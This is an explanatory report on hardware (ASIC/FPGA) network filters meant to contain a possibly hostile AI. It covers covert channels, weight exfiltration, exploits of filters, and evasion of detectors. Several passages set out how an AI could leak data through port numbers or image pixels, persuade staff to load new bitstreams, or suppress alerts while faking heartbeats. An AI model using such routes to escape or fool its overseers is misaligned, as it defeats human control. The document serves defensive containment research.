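# ASIC and FPGA filters for network messages from a hostile AI, and how well they resist hacking

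## What a hardware message filter is and what it would have to stop

A hardware message filter is a device on a network connection that uses fixed digital logic to accept or drop each message. No processor runs a program anywhere on a message's path through the device. A software firewall does the same job with a program, and an attacker who finds the right mistake in that program may be able to make the processor run other code. Governments, armed forces and power plant operators use hardware filters where they have to connect a trusted network to an untrusted one.

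The use proposed in AI safety is more demanding. An AI system that may be hostile runs in a data centre. All its traffic with the outside world goes through one monitored connection, and a device on that connection passes or blocks each message.

A hardware filter would address one part of a wider problem that researchers call containment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) defines containment as preventing an AGI (an AI system with general abilities like a person's) from tampering with its environment without authorization, while keeping testers' observations of it intact. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats "boxing" and "confinement" as synonyms for containment and mainly discusses software that confines other programs.

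*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device", not yet built, that would sit on every link between a data centre's computers and the outside. It would overwrite the parts of each packet in which a sender could hide information and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the rest. The device is meant for policing international agreements on AI, so the adversary is the company or state that runs the data centre rather than the AI itself. A filter against a hostile AI would have the same layout, and the sender could try most of the same tricks.

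A filter can also sit in front of the system it protects. Sandia National Laboratories' *Backplane filtering and firewalls* describes a small-scale example, with a logic device between the modules of an industrial control system and the shared bus they use to exchange messages. If one module starts sending harmful traffic, the device can cut that module off from the bus.

### Three things to prevent

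Stopping "harmful messages" can mean several different jobs, and a filter that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Some messages exploit a flaw in the receiving computer. For example, a program expects a name of at most 64 characters, the message supplies 5,000, and the surplus overwrites memory that the program later treats as instructions. The text needn't mean anything to a human reader. A filter against such messages has to check their form: lengths, permitted characters and the order of the fields. Macadam points out in *Hardsec*, an essay arguing for security based on reconfigurable chips, that the filter has to read the hostile data too, so a flaw in the filter can let the attacker take over the filter and then the original target.

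A filter would also have to stop theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. Training a leading model takes months of work and millions of dollars, but according to *CloakLM* (2026), a thief can reuse, adapt or sell access to the copy at negligible extra cost. The thief may be a rival, a foreign state or the AI itself. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, a wide range of goals could motivate an advanced AI to copy itself onto internet-connected computers. The packets that carry the weights out don't have to damage anything. A terabyte of weights can leave in small pieces that look like ordinary replies, so checking the form of each message does little to stop the theft, and designers turn to limiting how much data may leave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a "secure weight module", a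 tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, do all the computing with them inside, and offer the outside only a minimal set of functions enforced in hardware.

Other messages are harmful because of their meaning and can be well formed, such as a valid command to open the wrong valve, a recipe for a poison, or a friendly letter that talks an engineer into plugging in a cable. To block them reliably, a filter would have to determine what a message will do in the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a relevant theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues. They define a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans, and show that no procedure can compute it correctly for every R and D.

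The result applies only to the case of arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* notes, and it does not rule out a filter that blocks many harmless messages along with the harmful ones. A filter could stop every harmful message by blocking all messages, but people want to use the AI, so some messages have to pass. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. An AI that may answer only yes or no can still give the wrong answer to an important question.

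### Packets, processors and chips

Data crosses a network in packets, which are short blocks of data. Each packet has a header, which holds information such as addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. On standard Ethernet, the usual wired network, the payload is at most 1,500 bytes. A protocol is the set of rules that both ends follow. These rules define which fields a packet has, which values the fields may take, and the order in which messages may come.

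A processor is a chip that fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. With different instructions, the same chip does a different job. Firmware is the program a device keeps in its own memory to run itself. Printers, disks and network cards have firmware, so much of the equipment that looks like plain hardware is a small computer.

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has its logic set at the factory, and nobody can change it afterwards, even to correct mistakes. Macadam gives the example of TrustZone, a security feature in Arm processors. Researchers found ways around it on several platforms, and no one could patch the silicon. Because of this risk, chip designers often make such features highly configurable by software, but compromised software can then undo the protection.

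An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks and wires with no set function. It becomes a particular circuit when someone loads a configuration file, also called a bitstream. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language. Software tools then translate the description into logic elements, place these on the chip, route the wires between them, check that signals arrive in time, and write the bitstream.

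*LiHA* (2026) implements the same check, which verifies who sent a packet, in three places: an ordinary program, a small program in the operating system kernel, and an FPGA on the network card. Only the FPGA version does the check in a circuit. It delays a packet by 125 clock cycles on average, which is half a microsecond or less at the design's two clock rates.

Anyone who can load a new bitstream can change what an FPGA filter does. The management path is the physical connection used to load it, and Macadam wants that path physically separate from the wires that carry traffic. Reprogramming goes through particular pins on the chip, so an attacker who cannot get a signal to those pins cannot reprogram it. Wilding, in *An Introduction to Hardware Cyber Security*, a blog post for the vendor Nexor, first claims that an attacker needs physical access to reprogram an FPGA, but then concedes that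 there are ways to do it over a network. A cautious buyer should therefore assume that remote reprogramming is possible. Engineers can also build a processor out of an FPGA's logic blocks and run software on it. Macadam rules that out for security filters because they exist to avoid relying on software, so the words "FPGA-based" on a data sheet don't show that a filter meets this requirement.

A switch forwards packets from one cable to another. A programmable switch chip is an ASIC that lets its owner define which header fields it reads and what it does with them, within a fixed sequence of table lookups. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2020 work by Xing and colleagues in which such a chip removed hidden signals from traffic and had enough memory to track 200,000 connections at once. An ordinary processor beside the chip usually fills in the tables, so the switch's management path tends to run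 through software.

A product sold as a "hardware firewall" is usually a software firewall in a separate box. A processor (CPU) in the box runs the filtering program, perhaps with special chips to speed it up. Armada International's *Minimizing Risk with FPGAs and Hardware-Based Security* describes the result as a "somewhat less-vulnerable CPU in front of a vulnerable CPU". The article promotes an FPGA product from Owl Cyber Defense, so it may understate how secure these firewalls are, but it is right that a CPU does the filtering.

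### Allowlists, blocklists and data diodes

A blocklist filter lists the messages to drop and passes everything else. It works against attacks that someone has already seen and described. An attacker who can invent new attacks needs only one that is not on the list to get through.

A filter with an allowlist passes only the data that the list permits and drops the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) recommends blocking all flows by default and allowing only data known to be good. Its guidance covers cross-domain solutions, which are equipment that moves data between networks of different trust under enforced rules. Owl Cyber Defense's *Hardware-Based Filtering* advertises tools that generate a separate allowlist filter for each network segment. Allowlists work well for narrow traffic such as temperature readings, where a rule can specify the format and range, but poorly for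 English prose, because almost any string of letters is legal.

A data diode is a link on which signals can physically travel in only one direction, for instance an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A diode pointed towards the AI lets people send it data but carries nothing back. One pointed away from the AI protects the AI's computers from outsiders but does not restrict what the AI sends. Many protocols expect replies, so equipment at each end has to simulate the other side. The Australian guidance warns against relying on a diode without further checks.

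### The attacker

This report assumes that the attacker controls every bit of the messages it sends and when it sends them, and that it is a better hacker than any human. It has no physical access to the filter, the cables or the building.

According to a 2018 report by the US Council of Economic Advisers, cited by Wilding, hackers attack hardware less often than software because hardware is harder to reach, people understand it less well, and attacks on it have to be highly specialised. An attacker better than any human would have the understanding and the specialised skill, so only the difficulty of reaching the hardware would remain an obstacle.

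For comparison, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, plans for operations comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of the public state of the art and spend years on an attack with up to $1 billion. Such an operation can break into a building or plant an employee. The AI behind the filter may be smarter, but at first it can act only through its network connection. The draft also counts misaligned models, meaning models whose goals differ from those of their developers, as insiders that may try to copy themselves out, but it has no measures aimed specifically at that case yet.

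Much of this changes if the AI can also influence staff, updates or suppliers. An employee it has persuaded can load a new bitstream or carry out a disk. An update changes the filter by design, so an AI that can alter the update, or that wrote some of its code, doesn't need to break the filter with a specially crafted packet. This is plausible in the laboratories that Thiergart and colleagues consider, which are close to fully automating AI research. Most modern FPGAs can refuse any configuration file that lacks a valid digital signature, according to Armada International. That helps as long as the AI can't get at the signing key, but it might do so by persuading the people who hold it.

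Attacking the filter through its suppliers would be slower. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concludes that no single method of verifying a chip's authenticity gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur might alter the chemical doping of the transistors or swap the chip inside its package, and no patch can repair either after installation. FPGAs have some advantage because a saboteur at the factory cannot know which circuit the buyer will load later, apart from a few fixed features such as where the inputs and outputs lie. A chip made before a given AI existed cannot have been sabotaged by that AI during manufacture, though a state might have sabotaged it.

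### Subversion, evasion and bypass

Subversion means that the attacker changes what the filter does. For example, a malformed packet can make a software firewall overwrite part of its own memory, so that it runs the attacker's instructions and lets every packet through. The argument for fixed logic as a defence is that a circuit with a narrow range of possible behaviour gives an attacker little to exploit.

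Evasion means that a harmful message passes while the filter works exactly as specified. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with port numbers, which are carried in a packet's header and identify the program the traffic belongs to. The computer that opens a connection can choose its own port number fairly freely. If it uses 5000 to signal a zero and 5001 to signal a one, both numbers are legal and each connection carries a secret bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that makes 125 bytes a second, or about 10 megabytes a day. This is a covert channel, a way to send information through features of traffic that nobody intended to carry it. The gaps between packets can serve the same purpose. A filter that checks only whether the port number is legal leaks the same amount whether it is a program or an ASIC. A device that rewrites such free choices to destroy the signal is called an active warden.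 According to the Australian guidance, some leakage will remain wherever the data are complex, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, and equipment can only reduce the rate.

Bypass means that traffic leaves without crossing the filter, for example through a forgotten wireless chip on a server board. Cankaya and colleagues say that their whole architecture depends on the gateway being the only way out, and they name radio emissions, signals on the power line and heat as other possible channels. An AI without physical access may still be able to use some of these, because software can vary how hard a chip works and therefore how much power it draws.

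Crashing the filter counts as subversion if the device then passes traffic unchecked, because the attacker has changed what the filter does. If the device blocks all traffic instead, people lose their connection but nothing gets out. The Australian guidance also warns about attacks on the systems around the filter, such as those that keep its time, monitor it or manage its administrators' accounts. An AI that takes over an administrator's account and uses the management path to load new rules has also subverted the filter, even without sending a malformed packet through it.

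## The theoretical case that fixed logic is harder to subvert

A filter has to read hostile data, so it needs to be harder to exploit than the machine behind it. Macadam considers two ways to achieve this, one of which is to put several independent filters in a row so that an attacker needs a separate exploit for each. But the defender has to pay for every filter, and each one adds delay. Macadam leaves open whether the attacker's or the defender's costs would rise faster. The defender's probably would if the attacker is an AI that finds exploits cheaply.

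The other way is to build a single filter with far fewer openings. Programmers have tried this for decades with high-assurance software, for which they define the right behaviour for every possible input and then verify that the program matches the definition. Macadam objects that the work is slow and expensive, and that the finished program still runs on a processor that has flaws, such as Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers found in common processors. Engineers had designed processors that they could prove free of such flaws, but nobody sold chips based on those designs when he wrote.

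### Errors in programs and errors in tables

Macadam's alternative is to accept that designers will make mistakes and to limit what a mistake can lead to. A processor comes close to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions. This is why a small mistake in a program, such as a missing length check, can let the sender of a message make the processor run instructions that have nothing to do with its original job.

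A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. For example, a filter that should pass only decimal numbers such as 21.5 could have one state for the start, one for digits before the point, one for digits after it, and one for rejection. In the "after the point" state, a digit keeps the machine in that state and a letter sends it to rejection. If the designer gets one entry wrong, so that the letter x counts as a digit there, an attacker can get "21.x" through. The attacker still cannot make the machine open a connection or stop checking the digits before the point, because the table has no entry that does either.

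This holds only if inputs cannot overwrite the table, a requirement Macadam calls critical. If traffic could reach the memory that holds the table, a sender could edit it, which would in effect make the table a program. Macadam therefore wants engineers to load the table only through the separate management path. His rule against processors inside the FPGA guards against the same danger.

Trade writers have made stronger claims. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Hardware-Based Security (HardSec)* claims that an FPGA "becomes impenetrable" if reprogramming it requires physical access. Macadam's argument supports only the claim that an error has a narrow range of outcomes. For a filter, one of those outcomes is wrongly passing a message, which may be all the attacker wants. A hostile AI that finds the faulty entry can keep using it until someone corrects it. But the faulty entry doesn't let the AI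 run its own code inside the filter, which it could use to falsify the logs or attack the management network.

A second advantage Macadam describes is that an FPGA can do separate jobs in separate blocks of logic joined by fixed wires. Functions in a program usually share a processor and memory, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to alter or skip the others. In an FPGA, if block A checks addresses and block B checks lengths, an attacker with full control of A still can't route data around B. According to Macadam, this would be true even if A somehow contained a processor running malware. However, the attacker would have disabled A's own check, and B would have to treat everything from A as hostile.

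### How input becomes a program

The contrast between a program that can do anything and a table that can do little is informal. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* makes it more exact, and the more exact version favors hardware less.

Dullien begins with the machine that the programmer had in mind. He argues that, since every real computer has finite memory, one can describe any real program as a finite-state machine, though perhaps a gigantic one. The programmer has only a general-purpose processor, so she writes a program that imitates the intended machine on it. The processor can be in far more states than the intended machine can. Some of them represent intended states, and others occur briefly between intended states. Dullien calls the rest "weird states". A processor can end up in one because of a programming mistake, a hardware fault that flips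 a bit in memory, or damage to the stored copy of the program.

When this happens, the program keeps applying its usual steps to data that no longer mean what the programmer assumed, and each new input sets off another step. The sender now has a new computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine, and the inputs are its instructions. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property of the intended machine. Since nobody designed the instructions, they tend to be awkward, and the attacker has to work out what each one does. This slows human attackers but may not deter a patient AI.

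Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the secret and deletes the pair. An attacker should have no better chance of getting someone else's secret than by guessing. Dullien writes one version of the server that keeps the pairs in a flat array, a row of memory cells it searches from start to end. A second, faster version uses linked lists, in which each entry also holds the memory address of the next. He then assumes a very powerful attacker that can pause the program at any moment, flip any single bit in memory outside a few protected cells, and let the program continue.

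Flipping a single bit is enough to break the linked-list version, in which each entry takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker stores and deletes pairs until one of its own entries sits directly in front of the victim's. It then flips a bit so that an address points one cell too far, and the server reads the attacker's secret as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server finds a match, prints the content of the next cell, and marks three cells as free. Marking them as free writes an address over the last one, which held the victim's password. In Dullien's example the new value is 12, which the attacker can predict, so it sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

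Dullien proves that the same power gives an attacker almost no advantage against the flat array. An attacker who cannot flip bits could match any result of a bit flip by sending at most 10,000 extra messages to fill and empty the other slots, a tiny number compared with the more than four billion possible passwords.

The attacker doesn't change the program or make it jump to the wrong place in either version. Dullien's toy computer keeps the program apart from the data, much as a device does when it runs only from read-only memory. Burning a software firewall's program into a chip therefore isn't enough to make it safe, because an attacker may be able to compute with the steps already there. A circuit can have the same weakness. If an FPGA with no processor kept a linked list of open connections in its on-chip memory, a corrupted address could make it misbehave in the way Dullien describes.

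Dullien also warns that experts often misjudge what attackers can exploit. For example, many believed that random bit flips from faulty hardware were useless to an attacker until researchers exploited them. So if a filter's designers can't think of an attack, that is only weak evidence that none exists. A proof, or a check of every case, is much stronger evidence.

### Matching the checker to the format

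How simple a filter can be depends on the messages it has to check. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats the set of valid messages as a language and the code or circuit that checks them as a recogniser for that language. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's ranking of languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them.

A finite-state machine can check a format such as "two digits, a point, one digit", but not whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, because it would have to track how many are still open. That takes a stack, a memory from which the machine removes the most recent item first. Formats in which one part determines the structure of another need a still more powerful machine. The most complex class includes formats for which no procedure can decide in every case whether a message is valid.

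Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a recogniser should have only as much computing power as its format requires, and that designers should keep the format as simple as the job allows. An attacker might use any spare computing power. They imagine an FPGA that engineers would reconfigure for each task to provide a finite-state machine or a stack machine and nothing stronger.

A recogniser can also be too weak for the format it checks. Some tools that look for hidden commands in database queries use finite-state models, which cannot fully check nested structures. Wassermann and colleagues defended this approximation because they had not found such structures in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four rules containing them in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A finite-state checker may therefore pass a query with unbalanced brackets. Checking a complex format with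 a simple circuit can thus make a filter easier to evade, even if the circuit itself is harder to subvert.

Most network protocols have length fields, which state how long another part of the message is. The classification that Sassaman and colleagues use puts such protocols well beyond what finite-state machines can parse. This is less of an obstacle in practice, because the classification assumes that messages can be arbitrarily long. Ethernet's 1,500-byte limit lets the filter copy the stated length into an 11-bit counter, which holds values up to 2,047, and count down. The filter can handle nested brackets in the same way if their depth is limited. Both methods require more states.

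For formats that are still too awkward, Macadam suggests transform and verify, an approach from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Software first converts the data into something simpler, and fixed logic then checks the result. For example, a date written with the name of the month becomes the number of days since 1 January 1970, so the FPGA only has to check an integer. More software on the far side turns the number back into a date. If a hostile AI takes over the first piece of software, it can get only integers in the permitted range through. But it can choose which integer, so the receiver may get a valid but wrong date.

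The filter and the receiver also have to read each message the same way. Sassaman and colleagues give an example involving the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. An attacker asks a certificate authority to certify a name that starts with PayPal's address, continues with a zero byte, and ends with a domain the attacker owns. The authority's software reads the whole name and approves it. Some browsers treat the zero byte as the end of the name, so the attacker can get them to accept the certificate as PayPal's without taking over either program.

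Simple formats also help here. For the weaker kinds of recogniser, a general procedure can determine whether two of them accept exactly the same messages. Above a certain level of complexity, no such procedure exists, and testing can find only some of the differences. The filter's designer may have to simplify the receiver too, which is difficult if it is an ordinary web browser.

### Counting the states

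A finite-state machine with 8 bits of state has 2⁸, or 256, possible states. If it reads 8 bits at a time, there are 256 possible inputs in each state, which makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 transitions. A computer can check all of them in less than a second, including those that start from states the designer never meant to use. It can then work out every state that an input sequence of any length could reach, and the result holds even if a superintelligence chooses the inputs.

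Adding the 11-bit length counter gives the machine 19 bits of state and about 134 million transitions, which a laptop can still handle easily.

One mebibyte of writable memory, a tiny amount by the standards of a phone, holds 8,388,608 bits. The memory alone therefore has 2 to the power 8,388,608 possible states, a number with more than 2.5 million digits. No one can check a machine with this much memory state by state. Its designers have to prove something about its structure, or test a minute fraction of the cases and hope that the attacker finds no flaw in the rest.

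### Memory that the sender can write

Real processors have finite memory too, so a laptop is also a finite-state machine, but with a vastly larger state table. Macadam acknowledges this when he calls processors "almost" Turing machines. A software firewall and a hardware filter therefore differ in degree, depending on how much of the device's state the sender can write and what that state then controls.

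The number of bits is only a rough guide. Dullien's flat array takes up 10,000 cells of 32 bits each, and those 320,000 bits are far too many to check exhaustively, yet he proved that it resists a strong attacker. A hardware filter may likewise hold a whole 1,500-byte packet while checking it. Every byte comes from the sender, but the bytes do little harm if the circuit only compares them with fixed rules and then forwards or erases them. The danger comes from stored bits that control what the device does later, for example as a memory address or an instruction.

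The safest arrangement is to judge each packet alone and reset the circuit afterwards. The circuit is then in the same state for every packet, so an attacker can't use one message to set up an attack in the next. Two common firewall jobs make this arrangement impossible.

Networks often split large messages into pieces, which may arrive in the wrong order. To check a whole message, a filter has to reassemble it, which means storing the pieces and keeping track of the gaps. The sender controls the size of the pieces and whether they overlap. If two overlapping pieces have different contents, the filter may keep one version and the receiver the other. According to Sassaman and colleagues, research on intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for attacks, found that the only remedy was to reassemble data exactly as each receiver does. The monitor then has to repeat a complicated task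 that already causes trouble in the receiver, and it may have exploitable bugs of its own.

The other job is tracking connections. A firewall that lets in only requested replies has to store a record of the requests. If a device tracked 200,000 connections, like the switch of Xing and colleagues, and each entry held just one 16-bit port number chosen by the sender, the sender could influence 3.2 million bits of the device's memory. How dangerous those bits are depends on the table's layout. Fixed slots resemble Dullien's flat array, while entries that point to other entries resemble his linked list. The designer also has to decide what happens when the table is full, because an attacker can fill it on purpose.

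A strict filter avoids both jobs by requiring every message to fit in one fixed-length packet and keeping no record of earlier messages. But ordinary web traffic won't pass through such a filter, so the operators need converters on both sides, which will almost certainly be software.

### Wrong rules and harmful meanings

Even a filter that nobody can subvert may enforce the wrong rule. If an engineer types 900 instead of 90 as the upper limit for a pressure setting, a provably correct circuit will let 900 through. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, examines a related problem in proof-carrying code, where an untrusted program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a policy, and the recipient checks the proof before or while running the program. Vanegue reviews attacks on the policy itself, on the assumptions about memory and on the simplified model of the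 machine. Unintended computation remains possible wherever the proof doesn't cover enough to exclude it.

A bigger gap is that a correctly formed message can still have a harmful meaning. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the receiver decodes a message correctly and then does something unexpected with it, which may be the most attractive cases for an AI that wants to cause harm. A circuit can check that a valve command contains a number from 0 to 100. It can't detect that 80 would flood the plant today because another valve is closed for repairs, unless it also receives the state of the other valves, which requires more inputs and memory. A language model could assess a letter in English, but it would be large, poorly understood software reading text that an adversary wrote for it.

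### Detectors that need updates

For some tasks, someone could surely build a system that even a superhuman hacker couldn't hack. A device that plays perfect noughts and crosses needs only a small lookup table, which never has to be updated because the rules of the game don't change. An attacker could subvert it only by physically tampering with it.

A network device can be hard to subvert if it has little contact with the attacker. Hardware in front of it drops all unexpected traffic and limits the rate of the rest. The permitted messages have a fixed binary layout and a maximum size. Each also carries a cryptographic code proving that the sender holds the right key, so an outsider without the key can't get any message through to the device. The code is of little use when the AI is the legitimate sender, because it would only confirm that the message came from the AI's own machine.

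The task becomes much harder if the device has to recognise that an AI has turned against its operators, because it must then analyse arbitrary traffic, which will need complicated software that the AI may be able to take over. Fixed logic can still limit some of the damage. The operators could divide the analysis among many computers and connect each one to a central supervisor only through a small FPGA, which sends alerts in one fixed format. An AI that took over one of the computers could put false details into an alert, but it couldn't send the supervisor any other kind of message. It could also crash the computer. To detect this, the supervisor would expect each computer to signal regularly that it is still running, perhaps 100 times a second.

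The AI could also suppress the detector's alerts but keep sending the signals that show the detector is running. To the supervisor, this would look the same as a detector that had failed to recognise the AI's behaviour. An AI that knows how to look harmless may avoid triggering alerts without hacking anything.

The need for updates makes matters worse. No one yet knows how to detect a hostile AI reliably, so operators will want to keep improving the detector. If they leave an imprecise detector unchanged, they have to choose between a sensitive setting that shuts down harmless systems and a tolerant one that lets hostile systems through. To build a precise detector that never needs updating, its designers would have to solve a very difficult problem for AI systems that don't exist yet. If operators keep updating the detector, the AI can attack the people who write the updates, the tools they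 use, or the channel that delivers the updates.

This is a good reason to separate the narrow check of format and volume from the detector. The check can stay in fixed logic for years. The detector can run on another device and change every week, as long as neither it nor its updates can loosen the check.

### Limits that bind any attacker

The case for fixed logic depends on the assumption that some things are impossible for any attacker, however clever. Vermeer and Heitzenrater defend this assumption as a hypothesis in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay summarising their report for RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits. They don't claim that a perfect defence is possible, but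 want to make attacks take more time, computing power or energy and be more likely to be noticed.

In one example, two people exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. As AIvan becomes more capable, eventually inventing new physics, they take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the intercepted text is equally compatible with every possible message of that length, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan decipher it.

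Some properties of a hardware filter rest on limits that hold however intelligent the sender is. For example, if a link can carry only 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of model weights needs more than 250 years to cross it. The claim that a sender can't change the filter's table is less certain, because it follows from the circuit diagram, which a real chip matches only approximately.

Rowhammer illustrates the difference. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same row can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. Seaborn and Dullien used this in 2015 to gain control of an operating system's core. They could run their own program on the target, whereas an AI that can only send packets to a device without a processor has much less precise control over the hardware. Still, the rule that a program can't write to forbidden memory had also looked like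 a fixed limit.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, objects that humans have already defeated many of the safeguards the report recommends. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached computers cut off from outside networks. Attackers can bypass shielding and encryption by manipulating people, and an AI may not need much bandwidth to do harm.

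Most of these failures leave the underlying limits intact. A one-time pad is still mathematically unbreakable after an employee hands over the key, but it no longer protects the messages. A safeguard can therefore rest on a real limit and still fail because of the people and equipment around it. A hardware filter would have the same weakness, since someone has to be able to change its rules.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain, that a failed attempt may expose the AI, and that operators can require several people to approve any important step. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one employee. If three have to agree and each decides independently, its chance falls to 0.1 percent. But colleagues talk and tend to find the same arguments convincing, so the real chance could be much closer to 10 percent.

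## How published hardware filters are built

John Rushby, a computer scientist, described a forerunner of today's filters in 1981. His example was a device that encrypts a computer's messages before sending them over a public network. The contents of each message pass through the encryption unit, but the header bypasses it because the network must be able to read the address. Hostile software inside the device could therefore hide secrets in the headers. Rushby placed a small trusted component, which he called a censor, in the headers' path. It passes only correctly formed headers. This limits how much the software can leak, so nobody has to verify the much larger program to limit leaks.

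According to Macadam, makers of government-grade encryption devices have relied on FPGAs for many years, but using FPGAs to filter hostile data is newer.

### Transform, verify, rebuild

A censor works well on short, rigid messages, but people also want documents and pictures. A PDF, for example, can contain fonts, scripts and other files, so a circuit that could check every valid PDF would be enormous. Everfox, a vendor of cross-domain equipment, recommends extracting a description of a PDF, discarding the original and building a new file from the description.

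In a design with a hardware filter, three devices handle each PDF. A computer on the AI's side reads the PDF and writes a plain record, which might hold a date, a supplier number and up to 50 lines, each with a short text and an amount. An FPGA checks the record and passes or drops it. A second computer, on the receiving side, builds a new PDF from each record that passes.

An AI that takes over the first computer can still put a false amount into a valid record. But the second computer never handles the original file, so a malicious font in that file can't reach it. The AI could still break into the second computer through a bug in how it handles valid records, but such a bug is much less likely than one in a PDF reader because the records are so simple.

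Tutin, writing for the vendor Glasswall, describes the same steps for pictures, which software converts to standard bitmaps before an FPGA checks them. He claims the rebuilt file looks identical and has "all threats removed". That may be true of malware, but the file can still carry stolen data. A bitmap of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three colour values per pixel, and nobody can see a change in the lowest bit of each. An AI could hide 3 million bits (375 kilobytes) there, and the FPGA would pass the picture because every combination of those bits is legal.

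### British and American requirements

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published transform and verify as part of a design pattern for importing data safely. Filter makers still refer to this pattern. For example, Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* advertises data diodes that implement "key stages" of the import pattern and of a matching pattern for exports.

The NCSC also issued 13 principles for cross-domain solutions, which Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* goes through one by one. The principles call for a hardware engine to check the structure of the simplified data, but they allow either hardware or software to check that the data are valid for the receiving application. A product can therefore follow the principles and still use software to check, for example, that a pressure setting is within its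 limits.

A filter against a hostile AI needs the import pattern to guard against attacks on the receiving computer and the export pattern to guard against theft of the weights.

In April 2026 the NCSC published new guidance on cross-domain architecture. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that six new design principles replace the old ones, which the NCSC no longer recommends for new end-to-end architectures. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the old principles will remain part of the NCSC's assurance scheme in the medium term, but the NCSC is retiring its import and export patterns and will replace them over time. A vendor that claims to follow "the NCSC pattern" is therefore referring to one that is being retired. Neither summary suggests that the NCSC now trusts hardware checks less.

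Digital Watch describes the new approach in NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) as a pipeline of functions that builds up confidence in the data. The guidance rejects the idea that cross-domain security is a single appliance between two networks. It is intended for organisations whose attackers can make or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several of them together. A hostile AI with superhuman hacking skills could do the same, although the NCSC wrote the guidance with human attackers in mind.

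The American programme, Raise the Bar, is a strategy covering all cross-domain solutions that protect classified government information and all those sold for export, according to *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, a page from the US National Security Agency. Green Hills Software, a vendor in this market, dates the first version to 2018 and says a White House memorandum of January 2022 requires agencies to report their progress. The detailed requirements are in a separate document. CSIAC (2024), a set of slides from a US defence information centre, lists version 4.1, dated July 2022.

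The main hardware requirement, as Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* describes it, is that all data going to or coming from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a hardware-enforced one-way link. Owl sells such links, so it has an interest in a strict reading of this requirement. Products must also pass a laboratory assessment before the NSA office can put them on its list of approved solutions.

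A one-way link doesn't check what crosses it. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, by Cliche, Brock and colleagues, says that designers have come to favour filtering in hardware because Raise the Bar recognises hardware as part of robust design. It cites Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, which mentions hardware only for one-way transfer. Raise the Bar is therefore good evidence that the US government wants physical control over the direction of traffic, but much weaker evidence that it wants filtering done in hardware.

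### The parts of a filter

A message first reaches the protocol break, which *Secure Delivery of a Payload* (Robbins, 2014) describes as a catcher and a thrower. The catcher stands in for the receiver. It accepts the sender's connection, extracts the content and passes it to the thrower, which opens its own connection to the receiver. An attack on the networking software can therefore hit the catcher but has no direct route to the receiver. The break also removes many covert signals. For example, if the AI encodes bits in its choice of port number, they go no further than the catcher, because the thrower picks its own port.

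This is less clean when traffic flows both ways. Robbins points out that the catcher then usually has to pass along some protocol details with the content so that the thrower can continue the exchange. Each detail is another field the filter has to check, and the AI may be able to choose its value.

The usual design has two one-way links, one for each direction, each with its own filter. An AI connected this way can still exchange messages with the outside world. The export circuit has no wires that could carry data back, so the designer can examine each direction separately.

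The parser checks the form of the message. *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes* (Dahlstrom and Taylor) gives a tiny example grammar, in which a valid message is an "a", then at least one "b", then a "c". The string "abbc" is valid, while "ac" is not. A circuit for this grammar needs five states: start, "a" seen, "b" seen, accepted and rejected.

The value checks come after the parser. A particular link usually allows only a small part of the messages that its protocol allows. Owl Cyber Defense gives the example of Modbus, a common protocol in industrial plants, where a filter might permit only some message types and only values within certain ranges. The designer can narrow the choice further by changing what the messages mean. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* describes 2026 government guidance that recommends abstracting, where possible, the instructions that industrial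 equipment receives from the internet. For instance, an AI that advises a power plant could choose one of four operating plans that engineers have already tested. The filter then has to check only a two-bit number, and the AI can't combine valve settings in a way nobody foresaw.

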